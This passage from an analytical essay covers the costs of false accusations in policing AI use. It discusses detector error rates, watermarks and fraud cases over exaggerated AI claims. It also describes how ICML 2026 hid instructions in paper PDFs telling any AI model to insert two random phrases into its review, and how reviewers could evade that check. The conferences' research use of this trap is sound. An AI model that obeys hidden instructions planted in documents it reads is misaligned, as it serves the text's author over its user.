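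The tool is equally accurate in both cases, but the second has fewer guilty people and about the same number of innocent people. In a starker example from *Who Wrote This?*, 1% of essays are AI-generated and the tool has a 5% false-alarm rate, so only about 16% of the essays it flags are AI-generated.

A successful disclosure rule makes this problem worse, because as more AI users disclose, a larger share of the remaining accusations are wrong. If 2,000 of the 10,000 works used AI and 90% of their authors disclose it, the publisher needs to check only the other 8,200. Among these, the tool correctly flags 160 and wrongly flags 80, so a third of the accusations are wrong.

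Real detectors make different errors on different kinds of writing. In *Style as a Confound* (2026), their false-alarm rates on the same human-written academic papers ranged from under 1% to nearly 100%. Better engineering can't completely eliminate false alarms. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, proves that if some students' natural writing overlaps with AI output, any useful detector that relies on a single text must wrongly flag some of them, because it has no information about how each student normally writes. The number of false accusations depends on the overlap, so the proof doesn't show that they must be common, but it supports looking at drafts and other evidence before punishing anyone.

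### How false accusations limit the penalty

False accusations weaken penalties in the same way as they weaken reputation, so the platform needs a higher penalty. Let *α* be the chance that the platform punishes somebody who used no AI. If hiding AI use earns an extra *g* compared with working by hand, a penalty prevents it only when

*p* > *g* / (*β* − *α*)

False alarms barely change the required penalty when a tool catches 80% of AI use and wrongly flags 1% of human work. But if a marketplace relies on customers' hunches, which catch 10% of hidden AI use and lead it to punish 5% of honest sellers, the penalty has to be more than 20 times the gain from cheating. Without false alarms, it would have to be more than 10 times the gain. Sellers who disclose their AI use can't be wrongly punished for hiding it.

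Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, used a laboratory game to test how theft changes when the guilty escape punishment or the innocent are punished. Students chose whether to take €10 from another participant, and the fine was €10. When every thief was fined and nobody else was, 29% stole. This rose to 81% when half the thieves escaped the fine, and to 87% when every thief was fined but so were half the honest players.

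A 1% error rate would produce much smaller effects. The fine only just cancelled the gain from stealing, so even a small error rate made theft profitable, and a 50% rate made it very profitable. The somewhat stronger effect of wrongful fines disappeared when the researchers adjusted the players' starting money. People seem to have reacted mainly to what they could gain or lose, so lower error rates or a higher fine should restore much of the deterrence.

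Penalties can rise only so far, because honest people will leave if their expected losses become too large. Ignoring commissions, suppose the illustrator makes a profit of 0.2 on a portrait worth 1 and has no right of appeal. If the marketplace wrongly punishes 5% of honest sellers, any penalty above 4 turns her average profit into a loss. But a marketplace that catches only 10% of hidden AI use needs a penalty of 4.4 to lower the cutoff to 50%, so no penalty can both achieve that cutoff and keep her in business.

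The marketplace could demand better evidence. *Better that X guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer* extends Polinsky and Shavell's model to show that, when convictions are costly and the guilty are more likely to be convicted than the innocent, it is efficient to minimise wrongful convictions even if more guilty people escape. Suppose reviewing drafts cuts false alarms from 1% to 0.1% but also cuts the share of AI users caught from 80% to 60%. If 2% of works used AI, the share of accusations that are wrong falls from 38% to about 8%. To keep the cutoff at 50%, the penalty must rise from 0.025 to 0.23, which is still less than a quarter of the work's value.

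A marketplace that checks more works can set a much smaller penalty. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 works are human-made, and the marketplace uses the tool with a 1% false-alarm rate. If it checks every work, it needs a penalty of 0.025 for a 50% cutoff. It wrongly accuses 80 people, who lose 2 in total. If it checks one work in eight, it wrongly accuses ten people, but it needs a penalty of 4.4, so they lose 44 in total.

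In this comparison, checking everything is better only if being accused does little harm by itself. If each accusation also does an innocent person 0.6 of harm through lost time, stress and lost trust, the total harm is 50 either way. If it does more than that, the marketplace does less harm by checking fewer works. A quick, private appeal therefore helps honest makers more when a platform checks everybody.

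Platforms and publishers also control only part of the penalty. *You Will Be Accused of Using AI* (Illingworth, 2026) describes the novelist Jerry Falade, whose debut attracted a two-book offer reported at more than $2 million. After readers of the manuscript said it looked like AI, his agents withdrew it because they could no longer establish how it had been written. Falade denies using AI. A small formal fine would be little comfort to a writer in that position, since most of the loss came before anyone had proved anything.

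## Which checks on AI-use claims have changed behaviour?

In 2026 the organisers of a large machine-learning conference caught 506 reviewers who had used AI after agreeing not to, with much stronger evidence than Jerry Falade's agents had. They used a verification hook, which is any feature that makes a false claim easier to discover, harder to make or punishable. Several hooks have now caught many people. Showing that a hook made anybody else honest is harder, because it requires a comparison with similar people whom nobody was checking.

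### Hidden instructions in conference papers

Many researchers who submit papers to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) must also review other people's. For 2026, ICML set two rules on reviewers' use of language models. The stricter rule banned it, while the looser one let reviewers use the models to understand a paper or polish a review, but not to judge the paper's strengths and weaknesses. Authors could require the ban for their own papers, and reviewers said which rule they preferred. The policy warned that reviewers who broke their rule might have their own submissions rejected.

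*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers checked reviews for AI use. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any AI model to include both in its review. If both appeared, the reviewer had almost certainly given the file to a model. The hidden instructions made detection more likely, and the penalty for being caught was rejection.

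The random draw protects honest reviewers. If an honest review happens to contain ten of the 170,000 phrases, the chance that both of that paper's phrases are among the ten is about 1 in 300 million. Across the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban, the chance of at least one false match would be about 1 in 6,000. The organisers put the actual risk at 1 in 10,000. A person also read every flagged review, in case the reviewer had only noticed the instruction and mentioned it. By comparison, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human writing would make about 530 false accusations if people had written all 53,000 reviews.

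The marks exposed 795 rule-breaking reviews by 506 reviewers. The organisers deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of those reviewers. The other 108 were not reviewing in return for a submission of their own.

| Count | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 795 flagged reviews | About 91,000 main-track reviews | 0.9% |
| 795 flagged reviews | About 53,000 reviews under the ban | 1.5% |
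| 506 flagged reviewers | Roughly 11,000 reviewers under the ban | 4.6% |
| 497 rejected papers | 24,661 submissions | 2.0% |

A violation rate should exclude reviewers who were allowed some AI use. Calculated this way, the rate is 1.5% of reviews or 4.6% of reviewers. The share of rejected papers shows how widely the penalty applied, but not how many people broke the rule.

Even the higher rates are minimums, because the marks mainly catch people who give the PDF to a model and paste in its answer. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) developed the method, and in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* they found that more than 94% of marked reviews kept their mark after another model paraphrased them. But a reviewer can remove the hidden instruction or write the review from the model's notes, and the method was publicly known for almost the whole review period. Models also sometimes ignore hidden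 instructions, though in the organisers' own tests most models followed them more than 80% of the time.

### Did the ban change what reviewers did?

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed reviewers anonymously after the conference for *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. Of the 732 respondents who said they had worked under the ban, 22.5% admitted using a language model, even though the survey excluded everyone the marks had caught. If the respondents were typical, about 2,400 more reviewers broke the ban, and the marks caught fewer than one in five violators. The estimate is rough because most reviewers did not answer and the conference's best-rated reviewers were overrepresented.

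The penalty was also milder than it sounds. ICML accepted 26.6% of submissions, so a typical paper rejected as a penalty would probably have been rejected anyway. For a reviewer with one paper at stake and an 18% chance of being caught, breaking the ban lowered the chance of acceptance by about 5 percentage points and risked embarrassment. Many reviewers who admitted inappropriate use blamed their workload, and a busy reviewer might well accept that risk to save a day's work.

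The best evidence that the ban changed behaviour comes from an experiment inside the conference. Among reviewers who were happy to follow either rule, the organisers randomly assigned 1,008 to the ban and 912 to the looser rule. Kim and colleagues ran the AI detector Pangram on 500 reviews from each group. It classed 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the looser rule. Because the assignment was random, this gap of almost 13 percentage points is unlikely to reflect differences between the reviewers in the two groups.

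Some of that gap could come from concealment, since reviewers under the ban had a reason to reword AI text to sound human. But many reviewers seem to have obeyed. Of the 609 who explained why they had not used a model, 61.7% said they were following the policy.

The experiment cannot show how much of this obedience came from the hidden marks. Reviewers under the ban had agreed not to use AI, and they also risked having a paper rejected if the marks exposed them. ICML would have needed another group, with a ban but no marks, to separate the marks' effect from the rule's. The marks flagged 2.9% of reviews under the looser rule, almost twice the share under the ban. That comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because most reviewers had some say in which rule they got.

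In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers under the looser rule said they had used a model, mostly in ways that would never put a hidden phrase into a review, so the marks would miss most of this use.

### How accurate are detectors?

A detector needs only the finished text, so a publisher can use it without planting anything beforehand. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020 and on matching passages from four AI models. The free detector, RoBERTa, wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of the human passages, depending on the genre, while the three commercial detectors did far better.

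Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of the same three commercial detectors. It used 495 human passages by 99 authors, all written before ChatGPT's release, and 594 passages from newer AI models. For half of the AI passages, Epoch AI gave the model five samples of one author's work and had it imitate the style.

| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text flagged, 2025 test (range across genres) | 0–0.8% | 0–2.4% | 0–2.2% |
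| AI text missed, 2025 test (range across genres and models) | 0–2% | 0–7% | 0–4.5% |
| Human text flagged, 2026 test | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Plain AI text missed, 2026 test | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| AI text in an author's style missed, 2026 test | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| The same, for scientific writing only | 25% | 24% | 29% |

The 2025 figures somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy. Each detector gives a text a score, and the text counts as AI-generated if the score is above a chosen cutoff. For each detector and genre, Jabarian and Imas chose the cutoff that best separated the human and AI texts in their own test. Pangram's best cutoff was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1 for novels, which a marketplace could not have known in advance. Epoch AI used the default settings, so its results are closer to what an ordinary customer would get. Even so, a detector that makes no mistakes on 495 passages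 could still wrongly flag up to about 0.6% of human works, or 60 in 10,000.

A higher detector cutoff protects honest writers but lets more AI text through. Jabarian and Imas therefore suggest that an institution first decide how many false alarms it can accept, then compare how much AI text each detector misses within that limit. When false alarms were limited to 0.5%, only Pangram still detected AI text reliably.

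Both tests used texts that were wholly human or wholly AI-generated, but many disputes concern texts that mix the two. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Saha and co-authors, who ran five detectors on 50,156 reviews. The detectors often classed human reviews as AI-written after a model had polished them. Those reviewers would not have broken ICML's looser rule.

### What NeurIPS did with a detector

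The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) has a track for position papers, which argue for a view about the field. In 2026 the track required authors to write the paper largely themselves, using AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. Authors also had to disclose how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule.

NeurIPS (2026) reports that the track's chairs ran Pangram on about 970 submissions. Pangram divides a paper into passages and reports the percentage it classifies as AI-generated. It gave 28.2% of the papers a score of 100%, up from 8.2% in 2025. The rule and the signed statement did not persuade every author to write their own paper, though the increase might have been larger without the rule, since authors' use of AI was rising elsewhere too.

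The chairs worried that one AI-written sentence could make Pangram flag a long passage, so they repeated the test with passages of about 100 words. They then rejected 178 papers without a normal right of appeal:

- 77 that scored at least 90%
- 79 that scored at least 80% and had another warning sign, such as an author with a second rejected paper
- 22 that scored at least 50% and whose authors had denied using AI or declared nothing.

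Another 123 papers scored between 80% and 90%, and their authors had until 15 June to show that they had followed the rule.

The 22 rejections depended on what authors had disclosed. Under this test, an author whose paper scored 60% would have kept it after admitting AI use but lost it after denying AI use. ICLR similarly threatens to reject papers whose authors don't disclose extensive AI use. Such rules penalise lying without penalising admission. But they don't necessarily encourage full disclosure, because authors could protect themselves by admitting only to copy-editing when AI had written most of the text.

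Authors who used no AI seem fairly safe under the cutoffs. In the original test, none of 159 papers from a comparable 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT's release, scored even 50%. The evidence is weaker for authors who used AI only as the rule allowed. The chairs tested permitted edits on just ten text samples. Pangram flagged none of them, but a detector that wrongly flagged 20% of such samples would still have about a one in nine chance of flagging none of the ten. The cutoffs also miss some violators. When the chairs used the shorter passages, only seven of ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT scored 90% or more.

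NeurIPS has shown that a detector can find many papers that probably broke a rule. The 2027 submissions will give better evidence of whether checks deter violations, because authors will know that the chairs are prepared to check.

### Universities look for other evidence

An MIT committee (2026) was much less confident in detectors, calling them "quite unreliable" in its August report. That description fits the free detector in the 2025 test better than the commercial ones, although students may mix their own writing with AI text in ways that neither test covered. Instructors also told the committee that policing AI use had damaged their relationships with students, and students said they feared false accusations.

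It recommended oral exams, portfolios built up over a semester, and classroom conversations about work done at home. An oral exam can show whether a student understands the subject, which is usually what the teacher wants to know, even though it cannot prove who wrote an essay. A student therefore gains less from a false claim about AI use.

The committee also wants every class to post a clear AI policy and the reasons for it, according to MIT's *AI use policy and resources for instructors* (2026). This should reduce accidental rule-breaking, but it would not expose students who lie.

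### Records made during the work

Other checks collect evidence while someone is making the work. Content credentials are signed histories attached to a file, watermarks are hidden signals that an AI system puts into its output, and writing histories record how a document changed. Credentials and writing histories mainly make it harder to fake human work, while watermarks help detect AI use.

Watermarks have serious weaknesses as evidence. *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) cites studies in which paraphrasing, resizing or regenerating a work removed up to 99% of the signal. Other researchers have forged watermarks, which could make an honest artist's work look AI-generated. AI companies use incompatible systems, and some models that anyone can download add no watermark.

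A watermark also gives little indication of how much AI contributed. Suppose the illustrator generated a composition and painted over it. A platform might label the whole portrait as AI-generated if the watermark survived, but the portrait would look entirely human-made if her painting destroyed the watermark. Germani and Spitale still consider watermarks useful against automated accounts that publish AI content in bulk, where nobody has to judge how much a person contributed.

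Marks help customers only if a platform displays them, and the platforms that Rijsbosch and colleagues audited often did not.

The labelling laws in force by late 2026 are meant to make such marks routine. The EU's AI Act requires AI providers to mark generated content in a form that software can read. China requires both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata, and platforms must look for the hidden ones. California requires large AI providers to put hidden marks in images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool for finding them. Providers who break the Californian law risk a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and large platforms are due to start showing users provenance information in January 2027. The law does not cover text, so it will not help readers find out whether AI wrote a novel.

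These laws don't depend much on the user's honesty, because the AI system marks its output before the user decides what to disclose. The competitor who sells generated portraits would have to remove the mark or switch to a model that doesn't add one. That makes lying slightly more work, and careless sellers will probably get caught. But buyers who assume an unmarked picture is human work would reward the sellers who work hardest to hide their AI use.

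Writing histories are better at protecting honest people. Drafts and timestamps helped clear Simbarashe Kundizeza after the Caine Prize accusation. When authors appealed, NeurIPS asked them for a version history showing the paper before the AI edits, just after them, and as submitted. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that they had checked its edits.

A version history can support an accurate account of partial AI use, which a detector's score cannot do. It can still mislead, because a writer can retype generated text into a document little by little. But a faker has to invent plausible false starts and revisions, so lying takes more work when the checker demands more detail. Honest authors have to meet the same demands, and some will have worked in files that kept no history. Under the NeurIPS policy, authors had to provide a statement about AI use at submission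 but were not told to save their drafts.

### Penalties for exaggerating AI

Some companies exaggerate their use of AI rather than hide it, and American authorities have punished several of them. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, announced settlements with two investment advisers. Delphia agreed to pay $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000. Delphia had told clients that its AI used their personal data to choose investments. According to the SEC, the firm continued to make misleading claims until 2023, even though it had admitted to government examiners in 2021 that it had not used the data this way.

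A larger case concerns Nate, a shopping app whose founder raised more than $40 million from investors. He said AI completed customers' purchases automatically. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged him with fraud, alleging that almost none of the purchases were automatic and that workers in the Philippines completed them by hand. The technology news site The Information had reported on this manual work in 2022.

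The Federal Trade Commission has also acted against Workado, which advertised its AI detector as 98% accurate. The commission said in April 2025 that independent testing had found the detector only 53% accurate on general text. Its order barred Workado from making such claims without good evidence but did not impose a fine.

In each of these cases, government examiners with access to the company, journalists or a controlled test revealed the central fact, which customers had not discovered through ordinary use of the product. With that kind of access, a claim to use AI is easier to disprove than a claim not to have used it.

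The amount of money at stake also helps explain why regulators pursue exaggerated claims. An investor who has lost millions has far more reason to complain and hire a lawyer than a customer who overpaid for one portrait. The law may punish both lies, but a seller of AI-generated portraits has little reason to fear a federal investigation.

These cases show that the authorities can catch companies that exaggerate their use of AI, but not that other companies have become more honest. To test that, researchers would have to compare companies' claims with their actual use of AI before and after the penalties. Counting claims would not be enough, since companies that fear penalties might also stop making true ones.

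### What honest people pay

A check can do harm even when it never accuses the wrong person. ICML rejected whole papers, which also penalised co-authors who had broken no rule. Papers at the conference had at least three authors on average, so if the 497 rejected papers were typical, roughly 1,000 co-authors were penalised for somebody else's review. The organisers also deleted reviews of other authors' papers, some of which then needed new reviewers at short notice.

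Hidden instructions can also make reviewers suspect authors who did nothing wrong. NeurIPS planted them in 2026 as well, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). The computer scientist Sören Auer saw one after converting a paper to a Word document. He thought the authors had put it there to manipulate AI reviewers, so he initially rejected the paper. He changed his mind after finding similar text in a second paper, but suspects that other reviewers may have made the same mistake and not corrected it. NeurIPS told reviewers who reported the instructions not to penalise the authors.

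Auer also objects to treating reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, says researchers there overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of careless AI-generated reviews. Shah is not a neutral judge of his own scheme, but honest reviewers are also authors, and they benefit when other reviewers read their papers carefully.

Detectors put more of the burden on individual authors. At NeurIPS, 123 author teams had to reconstruct how they had written their papers or face rejection, and the chairs openly placed the burden of proof on them. An honest author who had used AI within the rules but kept no drafts could have had a paper rejected.

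Keeping records of AI use reduces some of that risk but introduces surveillance. Several respondents to ICML's survey proposed that conferences provide their own AI model and log how reviewers use it. Kim and colleagues point out that reviewers could still use other models, so the log would be most complete for people who followed the rules. Monitoring is more intrusive in education, where students may have little choice about accepting it. The Next Web's *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets* notes that EU law classes AI systems that monitor students during tests as high-risk.
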